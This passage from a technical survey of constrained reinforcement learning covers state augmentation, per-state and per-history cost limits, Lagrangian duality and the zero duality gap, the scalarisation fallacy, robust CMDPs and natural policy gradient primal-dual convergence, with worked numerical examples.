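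However, requiring every run to stay within the budget is stricter than limiting the expected cost. Suppose the budget is 0.4 and an action has a 10% chance of causing a cost of 1. An agent with promised budgets may take the action, because its expected cost is only 0.1 and the agent can promise a large budget to the branch where the cost occurs and a small one to the other. An agent that must keep every run within the budget may not take it, because a cost of 1 would exceed what remains in that run.

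A finite penalty is easier to use in learning but doesn't recover the expected constraint exactly. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state and subtract κ times a run's total cost if that total exceeds the budget. With an infinite κ, the optimal policy keeps every run within the budget. They also prove that a large enough finite κ makes the optimal policy meet the expected constraint. The required size is the reward lost by keeping every run within the budget, divided by

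φ = b − max_π E[ D if D ≤ b, and 0 otherwise ],

where D is the total cost of a run. For the robot, the lost reward is 1 and φ is 0.4, so κ must be at least 2.5. The penalised value of going fast with probability p is p(1 − 2.5), so the best choice is always "slow", with reward 0 rather than 0.4. The theorem guarantees that the policy is feasible, but the policy may be far from optimal. Adjusting κ doesn't help here, since the agent always goes fast for κ below 1 and always goes slow for κ above 1. At κ = 1 every p is equally good.

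Yu and colleagues adapt the idea to long-run averages, where an infinite penalty would make it hard to bound errors in the values. Their extra state variable z adds up the violation so far, so each step changes it from z to z + c − b, apart from rounding. The agent receives the reward r + Φ(z) − Φ(z + c − b), where

Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0, Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W, and Λ(z − W/2) for z > W.

The slope of Φ is the penalty per unit of cost. It is zero while the agent has a surplus, rises steadily until the accumulated violation reaches W, and then stays at Λ, which keeps the penalty at each step bounded. Over a whole run, the differences in Φ cancel, leaving the total reward minus Φ at the final z. The reward function on the augmented states is fixed, whereas adjusting a multiplier during training keeps changing the reward function and therefore the values being learned.

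With high probability, the resulting algorithm's total lost reward and total violation over T steps are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per step therefore tends to zero. This does not keep every run within a budget, because Φ is zero for negative z and the agent can build up a surplus over a long safe period and use it later without penalty. The proof assumes that the Slater margin is known and that the agent can travel between all states except those it eventually leaves for good, which excludes Haviv's separate chains. It also needs a fine grid for z, so with T = 10,000 each original state has about 4 million copies. Yu and colleagues give a running time proportional to T^{5/2} and describe the algorithm as the first computationally efficient one with √T guarantees in this setting.

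### Requiring the limit from every state

A third group of methods keeps the original state but applies a cost limit at every state. Chang calls a policy uniformly feasible if its expected cost from each state is no higher than that of a given threshold policy π_c. The limit at state s is V_c(π_c, s), so the designer needs a threshold policy whose expected cost is acceptable from every state. Chang considers only deterministic stationary policies.

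The simplest way to enforce this is to permit action a in state s only if

c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_c(π_c, s′) ≤ V_c(π_c, s).

Taking a permitted action and then following π_c costs no more than following π_c throughout. Applying this inequality repeatedly shows that a policy using only permitted actions also costs no more than π_c from any state. The agent can then solve an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions, where the usual Bellman operator is a contraction.

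But this test can exclude the best uniformly feasible policy, because it calculates costs as if the agent will follow π_c afterwards. Suppose there are two steps and γ = 0.9. In the first step the agent can take a shortcut, with reward 10 and cost 0.5, or wait, with reward and cost 0. In the second it can hurry, with reward and cost 1, or take care, with reward and cost 0. The threshold policy π_c waits and then hurries, so its cost is 0.9 from the first state and 1 from the second. Taking the shortcut and then taking care has a cost of 0.5 from the first state and 0 from the second, so it is uniformly feasible, and it earns 10. But the test assigns the shortcut a cost of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and forbids it, so the agent earns only 0.9.

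Chang therefore describes the solution as a lower bound and tries to improve it by solving the problem again with any budget the new policy leaves unused. The rewards never decrease, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum. In this example, the first round leaves no budget unused, so the procedure stops at 0.9.

Using the current policy's own costs to decide which actions are safe can also prevent convergence altogether. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent has to limit its probability of failure to 0.85 and otherwise finish as quickly as possible. In the first state it can try to go left, towards failure, or right, towards a second state. It moves as intended with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state it reaches the goal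 with probability 0.3 and returns to the first otherwise. The probabilities of failure from the first state are:

| First choice | Left on every return | Right on every return |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Right | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Going left is always faster. An agent that currently goes right estimates that going left has a failure probability of 0.82, so it changes its policy to "left". The probability then becomes 0.89, which exceeds the limit, so the agent changes back to "right", and the cycle repeats forever.

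Lee and colleagues stop the oscillation by keeping all past constraints, so an action that fails the test once stays forbidden. A poor early estimate can therefore permanently exclude a good action. They reduce this risk by first considering failure within one step, which does not depend on the later policy, and then extending the horizon step by step. The approximate version typically overestimates the probability of failure, which is safer but can reduce performance.

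The oscillation also depends on requiring the policy to be deterministic and stationary. An agent that chooses left about 82% of the time meets the limit of 0.85 exactly. The estimate of 0.82 is also correct for an agent with memory that goes left on its first visit and right on every later one.

### A multiplier for each state

The Lagrangian can also have a separate multiplier λ(s) for the constraint at each state. An algorithm then visits each state in turn and solves a small game between an agent that chooses the action and an opponent that chooses λ(s) to minimise the Lagrangian.

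The multipliers can be positive even when the problem is feasible. Zero is an optimal choice for the opponent against any fixed feasible policy, but the agent's policy must also be optimal given the multipliers. The delivery robot's problem is feasible and has a multiplier of 1, and a multiplier of 0 would make the robot always go fast. Complementary slackness requires λ(s) to be zero only if the constraint at s leaves some budget unused.

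This mistake changes the answer to Haviv's problem. Suppose the algorithm first solves the game at y, where both actions meet the limit of 0.125, and chooses b with a multiplier of 0. If it then counts only the cost of chain 1 at x, it gets 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1 and again finds a multiplier of 0. Action b now looks optimal from both states, but the actual expected cost from x is 0.15, which exceeds the limit. The algorithm has solved a different problem, in which the constraint at x excludes costs incurred after reaching y. If the limit applies in full at both x and y, the only feasible choice is a, and the multiplier at x must be at least 200.

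Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from observed transitions, can use a logarithmic barrier in place of the opponent. The agent maximises V_r + (1/l) log(b − V_c), which is equivalent to penalising V_c with a multiplier of 1/(l(b − V_c)). For the robot, the maximum is at p = 0.4 − 1/l, where the multiplier is 1. As l grows, the policy approaches the true optimum while staying within the safety limit, and the multiplier does not vanish.

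This works for a single decision. Over several steps, the logarithm of an expected total is not a sum of terms from separate steps, so the usual Q-learning update does not apply directly. Stopping the discounted sum after T steps gives an error bound that shrinks like γ^T, but the bound does not include the error from estimating the values from samples.

### Limits after every history

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected discounted cost from the current state s onward to stay within a limit θ(s) after every history that can occur. This addresses the squandering problem. A lottery winner whose future has a limit of 0.3 cannot choose to be broke more than 0.3 of the time, however unlikely the win was.

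Stationary policies are no longer sufficient. In an example from Gan and Mandal, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a third, where the agent can take an action with reward 1 and cost 1. The cost limit is 0 in the first starting state and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy can never take the action, because its choice cannot depend on where the run began. An agent that remembers the starting state can take the action after starting in the second, for an expected discounted reward of γ/2. Gan and Mandal also show that even approximating the best stationary policy is NP-hard.

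Value-set iteration, a recursion over sets from work on computing equilibria in games, can be adapted to solve the problem. For each state, the algorithm keeps the set of all pairs of reward and cost values that might be achievable. In each round, it keeps a pair only if the cost is at most θ(s) and some mixture of actions, followed by pairs still in the successor states' sets, produces the pair. The agent then carries a target pair from state to state, much like a promised reward and a promised budget, and doesn't need to store its full history.

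This update is not generally a contraction and can have several fixed points, one of which always assigns an empty set to every state. Gan and Mandal instead use the fact that larger input sets always give larger output sets. If the algorithm starts with sets that contain every possible pair, each round can only remove pairs, and the sets shrink to exactly the achievable pairs.

An approximate version uses a grid. For a fixed discount factor γ, it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the permitted loss of reward and δ is the permitted violation of each limit. But with γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the grid has a spacing of 0.005 and about 16 million points per state, so the practical implementation searches for the corners of each set instead of checking every point.

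## When can a constraint be replaced by a penalty in the reward?

In a standard CMDP, a penalty with the right multiplier λ gives the same optimal value as the constraint, but it often fails to single out the optimal policy. The designer picks λ, replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost, and solves an ordinary Markov decision process. This avoids the larger state spaces of the previous section.

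Designers often choose the weight λ by hand. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue that this can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects λ to the cost of the resulting policy. Their main result is that λ can instead be found by solving a second, much easier optimisation problem.

### Why the duality gap is zero

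For each price λ ≥ 0, let

d(λ) = max_π { V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b) }.

This maximum is never less than V_r(π*), because it is taken over policies that include π*, whose cost is at most b. Every nonnegative multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and V_r(π*).

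The dual problem is easy in one respect, because d is a maximum of linear functions of λ and therefore convex, with only one variable per constraint. The original problem is not convex in the policy, as the two-door example in the first section shows. Non-convex problems often have a positive duality gap, but Paternain and colleagues prove that this one has no gap if rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds.

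Their proof starts from the occupancy measure. Because rewards are bounded, we can exchange the sum over time and the expectation, so V_r and V_c are linear in the occupancy measure even though they are not linear in the policy. The set of occupancy measures is also convex. In a finite problem, this follows from the linear flow equations, since any weighted average of two solutions is another solution.

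Let F(b) be the highest reward achievable with budget b, which Paternain and colleagues call the perturbation function. Suppose π₁ is optimal for budget b₁ and π₂ for budget b₂. The average of their occupancy measures, with weights μ and 1 − μ, is the occupancy measure of some policy. Cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy has cost at most μb₁ + (1 − μ)b₂ and reward μF(b₁) + (1 − μ)F(b₂). The best policy for the averaged budget does at least as well, so F is concave.

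A concave function has a straight line that touches it at b and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ* be the slope of this line. It isn't negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward. Then

F(b′) ≤ F(b) + λ*(b′ − b) for every budget b′.

Any policy π is feasible for a budget equal to its own cost, so V_r(π) ≤ F(V_c(π)) ≤ F(b) + λ*(V_c(π) − b). Moving the last term to the left gives V_r(π) − λ*(V_c(π) − b) ≤ F(b) for every policy, so d(λ*) ≤ F(b) = V_r(π*). Since d(λ*) is also at least V_r(π*), the two are equal.

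The Slater condition ensures that the line has a finite slope, because it places b strictly inside the range of achievable budgets. At the edge of that range the line can be vertical. For example, suppose a doctor chooses a dose a between 0 and 1, with reward √a, cost a and a budget of zero. Then d(λ) = 1/(4λ) for λ ≥ 1/2, which approaches the optimum of 0 as λ grows but doesn't reach it at any finite λ. In a finite problem F is piecewise linear, so a finite slope exists whenever the problem is feasible. This is why Haviv's problem has a multiplier, 200, even though it fails the Slater condition.

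The proof also needs reward and cost to have the same discount factor, since otherwise one occupancy measure cannot describe both. Different discount factors make the problem much harder in general. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's 2000 theorem that checking feasibility is NP-hard for m states and 2m − 1 constraints with distinct discount factors.

### How high the price can be

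The optimal multiplier λ* is the slope of F at b, so it measures how much reward an extra unit of budget would buy. This gives a quick proof of the bound from the first section. Because F is concave, its slope at b is at most its average slope between b − ξ and b. The Slater policy π̄ is feasible for the budget b − ξ, so F(b − ξ) ≥ V_r(π̄), and therefore

λ* ≤ (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ.

Strict safety requirements can make this bound very large. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that must stay in a safe set up to step T with probability at least 1 − δ. It guarantees this by limiting the expected discounted time outside the set to γ^T δ. With γ = 0.9, T = 50 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.00026. When costs are nonnegative, the Slater margin ξ can't exceed this limit, so the general search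 range from 0 to 1/((1 − γ)ξ) extends to at least 38,000. The true multiplier may be far smaller, but an algorithm that relies on this range lacks the information to narrow it.

If no policy is feasible, there is no optimal multiplier. Suppose every policy has a cost of at least c_min, which is above the budget b. Then d(λ) is at most the highest unconstrained reward minus λ(c_min − b), which falls without limit as λ grows. An algorithm that raises λ in proportion to the excess cost will keep raising it. For instance, if the delivery robot's lowest possible cost were 0.5, the budget 0.4 and the step size 0.1, the multiplier would rise by at least 0.01 every round. A multiplier that keeps growing is therefore a warning that the budget may be impossible to meet. Capping the multiplier removes this warning, and the algorithm may then settle on a policy that breaks the constraint.

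### The right price can give the wrong policy

For the delivery robot, which goes fast with probability p, the Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.4), which equals (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ. The best policy is "always fast" when λ is below 1 and "always slow" when λ is above 1, so d(λ) is the larger of 1 − 0.6λ and 0.4λ.

| Price λ | Policies that maximise the Lagrangian | d(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always fast | 0.70 |
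| 0.9 | always fast | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | every policy | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | always slow | 0.44 |
| 2.0 | always slow | 0.80 |

The minimum is 0.4, reached at λ = 1, and it equals the constrained optimum, as the theorem requires. But when λ = 1, the penalised reward r − c is zero for both actions, so every policy maximises it. An ordinary learning algorithm could return "always fast", which has a cost of 1, or "always slow", which earns no reward, and choosing a different λ does not solve the problem.

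Fixing the optimal multiplier λ* and maximising r − λ*c does not always solve a CMDP. Ding and colleagues call the belief that it does the scalarisation fallacy, and they trace the point to the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The post refutes the belief by noting that every ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal deterministic policy. If maximising r − λ*c were enough, every CMDP would have one too, but some do not. An optimal policy π* does maximise the Lagrangian at λ*, but other policies may also maximise it, so a policy that maximises it need not solve the CMDP.

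The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each option with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. But if she played rock every time, Bob could switch to paper and win. Only the uniform strategy leaves him nothing to gain. In the robot's case, the multiplier corresponds to Bob. At λ = 1, every p gives the same Lagrangian, but raising λ would reduce it if p is above 0.4, and lowering λ would reduce it if p is below 0.4. Only the policy with p = 0.4 forms a saddle point with λ = 1, meaning that changing the policy alone can't increase the Lagrangian and changing λ alone can't reduce it.

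Even when the duality gap is zero, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ* may not solve the CMDP. Zero gap means only that the CMDP and its dual have the same optimal value. To solve the CMDP, the policy must also stay within the budget, and use the whole budget if λ* is positive.

This is easy to fix when there is one constraint, the problem is finite and the solver is exact. The best policy for a penalty weight just below λ* has an expected cost of at least b, and the best policy for a weight just above λ* has an expected cost of at most b. The agent can pick one of the two at random at the start, with probabilities that make the expected cost exactly b. With several constraints, the agent may need to combine more policies, and it is harder to tell which ones.

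In a finite problem, F consists of straight edges joined at corners, and the corners belong to deterministic policies. If the budget lies strictly between two corners, λ* is the slope of the edge, and all the policies along that edge have the same penalized reward. If the budget lies exactly at a corner, λ* can take any value between the slopes on either side, and any penalty strictly between those slopes selects only policies whose cost equals the budget and whose reward is the highest the budget allows. A fixed penalty can therefore replace the constraint when the budget matches a corner, but a budget set by a regulator or an engineer rarely will.

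Paternain and colleagues state in both papers that varying the penalty weights traces the same Pareto front as varying the constraint limits. This front is the set of outcomes where reward cannot rise without a higher cost. In finite problems, however, penalties select the corners of the front and reach the edges between them only when policies tie for the highest penalized reward. The robot's front is a single edge, from cost and reward 0 to cost and reward 1.

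### A task that no fixed penalty can specify

Even in a problem with several states and constraints, the right penalty weights can give every policy the same penalized reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. In cost form, each step outside R₁ has a cost of 1, with a budget of 2/3, and likewise for R₂.

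One solution is to choose each available action with probability 1/2, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each room. No feasible policy can spend more time in R₀, because the two constraints require the agent to spend at least two thirds of its time in the other rooms.

Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the shares of time in the three rooms. With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the Lagrangian is

x₀ + λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ − (λ₁ + λ₂)/3.

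If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ as often as possible, which is every second step. That leaves half the time for R₁ and R₂, so at least one of them gets less than a third of the total time. If at least one multiplier is above 1, the best policy stays permanently in the room with the higher multiplier and never earns the reward for time in R₀. If one multiplier equals 1 and the other is lower, the best policies neglect the room with the lower multiplier.

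That leaves λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The Lagrangian is then 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for every policy, since the shares add up to one. This is both the minimum of the dual and the true optimum, so the gap is again zero. But every policy now maximises the Lagrangian, including one that never visits R₂, so finding the right one still requires solving the original problem. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constrained learning can solve tasks that no fixed weighting of the rewards can specify.

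*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a stationary reward function, one that depends only on the current state and action, cannot express goals that are convex functions of the long-run distribution over states and actions. This class of problems includes CMDPs.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single scalar signal. These results rule out a version in which the signal must be a fixed function of the original states and actions, but not versions in which the reward changes over time or the state contains more information.

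### Keeping the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the multiplier to the state and keep adjusting it after training. During training, the agent sees many values of λ and learns a policy π(s, λ) that maximises the penalised reward for each of them. This is an ordinary learning problem. During use, time is divided into epochs of T₀ steps. The agent follows π(s, λ_k) in epoch k, measures its average cost ĉ_k, and sets

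λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(ĉ_k − b)),

where η is a step size. Overspending raises the price for the next epoch, and underspending lowers it.

The theorem assumes that the Slater condition holds, that |c − b| never exceeds some number B, and that each epoch's average cost is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's cost value. Under these assumptions, a run's long-run average cost is at most b with probability one, and the expected long-run average reward is at least V_r(π*) − ηB²/2.

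The reward guarantee follows from zero duality gap and a short calculation, given here for one constraint. Squaring the update gives

λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k(ĉ_k − b) + η²B².

The policy π_k maximises the Lagrangian at λ_k, so its Lagrangian is d(λ_k), which is at least V_r(π*). It follows that λ_k(V_c(π_k) − b) is at most V_r(π_k) − V_r(π*). Put this into the inequality, take expectations, and add up K epochs starting from λ = 0. Since the final λ² cannot be negative,

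0 ≤ 2η Σ E[V_r(π_k) − V_r(π*)] + Kη²B².

Dividing by 2ηK gives the bound. Each epoch raises the multiplier by at least η(ĉ_k − b), so the total excess cost over K epochs is at most λ_K/η. The Slater condition keeps λ_K from growing in proportion to K, because when the multiplier is large, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a cost below the budget. The average excess cost therefore falls to zero or below as K grows.

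The guarantee still allows the delivery robot to exceed its budget for many deliveries at the start. Let each delivery be one epoch, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0. A fast delivery raises λ by 0.06 and a slow one lowers it by 0.04. The robot goes fast 17 times in a row before λ passes 1, and from then on about two deliveries in five are fast. The long-run averages are right, but the first 17 deliveries exceed the budget by a total of 10.2. With η = 0.01, the bound on lost reward falls from 0.018 to 0.0018, but the initial run of fast deliveries grows to about 167. Starting λ near 1 would avoid most of this run, if the designer had a good estimate of that threshold.

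The policy in this process does not converge to an optimal one. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues simulated the three-room task for 1,000 epochs, the probability of staying in R₁ kept jumping between 0 and 1, while the average share of time spent there was a third. An operator therefore cannot stop updating λ and keep the latest policy. The multiplier serves as the agent's memory because it is proportional to the total violation so far, except that it cannot fall below zero. It is much like the variable z that Yu and colleagues add to the state.

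In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time, respectively, in four regions of a square area. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. This is encouraging, but the theorem concerns infinitely long runs and doesn't establish how soon a run will meet its requirements.

The assumption about unbiased estimates also matters. Suppose the budget in Haviv's problem were 0.14 instead of 0.125. Always choosing a would then strictly satisfy the constraint from x, so the Slater condition would hold. But half of the runs would still enter chain 1 and spend 0.2 of their time in unsafe states, and adjusting λ could not change that. The theorem doesn't apply because costs measured inside chain 1 are a biased estimate of the expected cost from x.

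Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest averaging the policies from all epochs as an alternative. This works if the agent draws one policy and follows it for a long time, but averaging the action probabilities can fail in the three-room task, as it did with the two doors. Suppose the agent spends a third of its epochs alternating between R₀ and R₁, a third alternating between R₀ and R₂, a sixth staying in R₁ and a sixth staying in R₂. Ignoring the moves between epochs, it spends a third of its time in each room. If it averages the action probabilities instead, then once in R₁ or R₂ it stays there with probability only 1/6 per step. It therefore spends about 45% of its time in R₀ and 27% in each of R₁ and R₂, which breaks both constraints.

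If the Lagrangian has only one maximiser at λ*, that maximiser must be π*, so none of this is necessary. Adding an entropy bonus to the reward is a way to remove ties, and a later section covers how this affects convergence.

### When policies must be deterministic

The proof of zero duality gap relies on blending policies, so it can fail if the agent is not allowed to randomise. A delivery robot that must always go fast or always go slow has a constrained optimum of 0. The minimum of the dual is still 0.4, because for every penalty weight some deterministic policy maximises the penalised reward, so the duality gap is 0.4.

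This failure does not carry over to many problems with continuous states. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the process is non-atomic, meaning that no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. Under this assumption, deterministic policies can achieve every pair of reward and cost values that randomised policies can. The set of achievable pairs is convex, and with a Slater condition the duality gap is zero again.

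A deterministic policy can use noise in the state in place of a coin toss. Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor whose reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The robot can go fast when the reading is below 0.4 and slow otherwise. This rule is deterministic, and its reward and cost values are both 0.4.

Rozada and colleagues consider the assumption mild for physical systems, where random disturbances are common. Their main example is a linear system with Gaussian noise. But the equivalence may require a policy to depend on details of the state that are irrelevant to the task, such as the sensor reading here. Such a policy is reproducible, which helps with audits, but it is hardly easier to justify than a coin toss. Rozada and colleagues also note that recovering the policy isn't easy even when the optimal multiplier is known.

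Neural networks restrict the available policies in a different way, which a later section takes up.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

A robust CMDP replaces the known transition probabilities with a set of possible ones. The agent maximises its worst-case reward value over the set, and its worst-case cost value must stay within the budget. Robust CMDPs are meant for systems that learn in a simulator and then operate in a world that differs from it.

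Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that some robust CMDPs have a strictly positive duality gap. Their counterexample has two states and one uncertain transition probability. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) had applied the zero-gap result from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to a robust problem, although that result concerned known dynamics.

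In a similar example that can be worked out by hand, a machine earns a reward of 1 for each step it works, but each working step also heats it and has a cost of 1. While working, it can request a one-step cooling break, which is granted with a fixed but unknown probability m between 0.25 and 1. The machine starts at work and requests a break with probability q at each working step. With γ = 0.8, the discounted share of time it spends working is 1/(1 + 0.8qm).

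The worst-case reward occurs at m = 1, when the machine rests most, and the worst-case cost at m = 0.25, when it rests least. With a limit of 0.9 on the worst-case share of working time, q must be at least 0.556, and the best worst-case reward, also measured as a share, is 0.692. The relevant points for the dual are q = 0, with reward 1 and cost 1, and q = 1, with reward 0.556 and cost 0.833. These give the same penalized reward when the penalty weight is about 2.67. The dual reaches its minimum of 0.733 at that weight, about 0.04 above the best worst-case reward under the limit.

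Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex, because the worst-case dynamics depend on the policy. They also point out that ordinary robust value iteration cannot maximise the Lagrangian even when the Lagrange multiplier is fixed, because reward and cost may have different worst cases. In the machine example, no single value of m is the worst case for both reward and cost.

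The gap closes if the agent can draw a whole policy at random at the start. The machine could draw "never request a break" with probability 0.4 and "request a break at every working step" with probability 0.6. Its worst-case cost is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.833 = 0.9, and its worst-case reward is 0.733, which matches the dual. If the dynamics were known, some stationary policy would have the same values as this mixture. Here the matching stationary policy depends on m, so no single one works for every m.

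This argument holds more generally. The worst-case reward of a mixture is at least the average of its members' worst-case rewards, and its worst-case cost is at most the average of theirs, so F is concave over mixtures. The argument is consistent with a 2024 result by Zhang et al., which both Ma et al. and Ganguly et al. cite as proving strong duality for a different, randomised policy class.

Other methods avoid the dual. Ma and colleagues adapt an algorithm that improves the reward while the constraints hold and corrects the policy when they don't. They prove that their version converges to an approximately optimal feasible policy under certain conditions, at a rate that matches the best known lower bound if the set of possible dynamics is small enough. They caution that a positive gap does not by itself prove that every primal-dual algorithm will fail.

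Ganguly and colleagues replace the weighted sum of reward and cost with a maximum. For rewards between 0 and 1, let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the highest possible reward value. Their method then amounts to minimising

max{ (H − V_r(π))/κ, V_c(π) − b },

where V_r and V_c are worst-case values. With κ = 2H/ε, the solution earns at least as much as π* and exceeds the budget by at most ε. To see why, note that for π* the expression equals (H − V_r(π*))/κ, which is at most ε/2. The minimum can't be higher, so both terms must be at most this amount.

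This objective also removes the robot's ties. With ε = 0.1, and so κ = 20, the expression is lowest when (1 − p)/20 = p − 0.4, which gives p of about 0.43. As κ grows, p approaches 0.4. However, the objective is no longer an expected sum of rewards, so ordinary dynamic programming does not apply to it.

Ganguly and colleagues instead follow the gradient of whichever term is larger, using a separate procedure to compute worst-case values. In their tests, this took about a sixth to a half as long as an earlier method that uses binary search. They prove that the algorithm finds a policy with no violation and an optimality gap of at most ε after on the order of 1/(ξ²ε²) iterations, but here ξ is the slack of the optimal policy itself. With known dynamics, an optimal policy would have slack only if the constraint did not affect the best reward. If ξ is unknown, they allow a violation of up to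 ε, and the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations.

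## What do the standard algorithms provably converge to?

Most of the standard algorithms are guaranteed to reach either the constrained optimum on average over training or a local optimum with no stated rate of convergence. They improve a policy in small steps instead of solving the linear programme, which makes them usable in large problems. A primal-dual method searches for the multiplier at the same time as the policy, adjusting it after every step.

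### Why small steps can reach a global optimum

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that, in a CMDP, the reward value need not be concave in the policy's parameters and the set of feasible parameters need not be convex.

The two doors from the first section show both problems. If the agent opens the first door with probability x and the second with probability y, it reaches the prize behind them with probability xy, ignoring discounting. This product is not concave, which is why averaging the action probabilities lost half the successes in that example. Suppose the room behind the doors holds a hazard, and the safety budget lets the agent reach it with probability at most 0.2. A policy that opens only the first door is safe, and so is one that would open only the second, but the policy halfway between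 them reaches the hazard with probability 0.25, which exceeds the budget. On nonconvex problems like these, an algorithm that follows the gradient can generally get stuck at a local optimum.

Poor local optima are mostly not a problem, because the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure when the Lagrange multiplier is fixed. Let ν be the current policy's occupancy measure and ν* the best one for that multiplier. For any small ε > 0, some policy has occupancy measure (1 − ε)ν + εν*, and its Lagrangian is higher than the current policy's by ε times the gap between ν* and ν in Lagrangian value. If a small change in occupancy needs only a small change in the policy's parameters, there is always a better policy nearby unless the current one is already optimal, so every local optimum is global. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022) call this hidden convexity in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods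 for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

The condition on parameters matters when an agent opens neither door, because it then never reaches the second one. If it started opening the first door with probability ε, it would have to open the second every time to reach the prize with probability ε, which is a large change in policy. The gradient of xy at x = y = 0 is zero, so an algorithm that started there would not move. Ying and colleagues show that a table of action probabilities meets their condition if the agent spends at least some minimum share of its time in every state under every policy.

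### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

The method of Ding and colleagues uses the advantage A_r(s, a), which is the extra reward value from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. A_c is the same quantity for cost, and A_t = A_r − λ_t A_c is the priced advantage in round t. Each round makes two updates:

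π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) exp( η₁ A_t(s, a)/(1 − γ) ) / Z_t(s),

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η₂ (V_c(π_t) − b), cut off at 0 and at 2/((1 − γ)ξ).

The first update raises the probability of actions with a positive Lagrangian advantage, and Z_t(s) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The second update raises the multiplier when the policy exceeds the budget and lowers the multiplier otherwise. The multiplier is capped at twice the general bound on λ*, and the proof uses the gap between the cap and the bound.

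An ordinary gradient step weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, so the policy changes slowly in rarely visited states. The natural gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in parameters alters the action probabilities. In a table with one parameter per state-action pair, the visit frequencies cancel and leave the formula above. For a version with ordinary gradients, Ding and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee, that the average errors shrink like T^(−1/4), with a bound that grows with the number of states and actions. That proof also requires a starting policy whose reward value is at least V_r(π*).

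The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, exact values and gradients, and the Slater condition with a known margin ξ. With |A| actions, η₁ = 2 log |A| and η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, it gives the following after T rounds:

average optimality gap ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T),

average violation ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √T).

The average violation here is the amount by which the mean of the cost values exceeds b, or zero if it doesn't. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, although the algorithm must still compute an advantage for every state-action pair in each round.

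These worst-case bounds are loose. With γ = 0.9, the first one is 700/√T. It falls below 10, the largest possible reward value, only after 4,900 rounds, and guaranteeing an average gap of 0.1 takes 49 million rounds. The theorem is more useful for showing that the method can't settle on a bad local optimum than for deciding when to stop training.

The delivery robot example shows how the individual policies behave. Suppose T = 100, so that η₂ = 0.2, and the algorithm starts from p = 0.5 and λ = 0. Going fast is barely penalized at first because λ is small, so the first two updates raise p to 0.80 and then 0.94. λ passes 1 after ten updates, when p is above 0.999, and p does not fall below 0.4 until the twenty-first update. Later policies swing back and forth in the same way, which is why the theorem is about averages.

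### How the proof works

Define the priced gap in round t as

G_t = V_r(π*) − V_r(π_t) + λ_t (V_c(π_t) − V_c(π*)).

A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, states that (1 − γ)G_t is the mean of A_t(s, a) over the states and actions that π* visits. The policy update gives a formula for A_t in terms of log(π_{t+1}/π_t) and log Z_t. Substituting it gives

η₁ G_t = D_t − D_{t+1} + E[log Z_t(s)],

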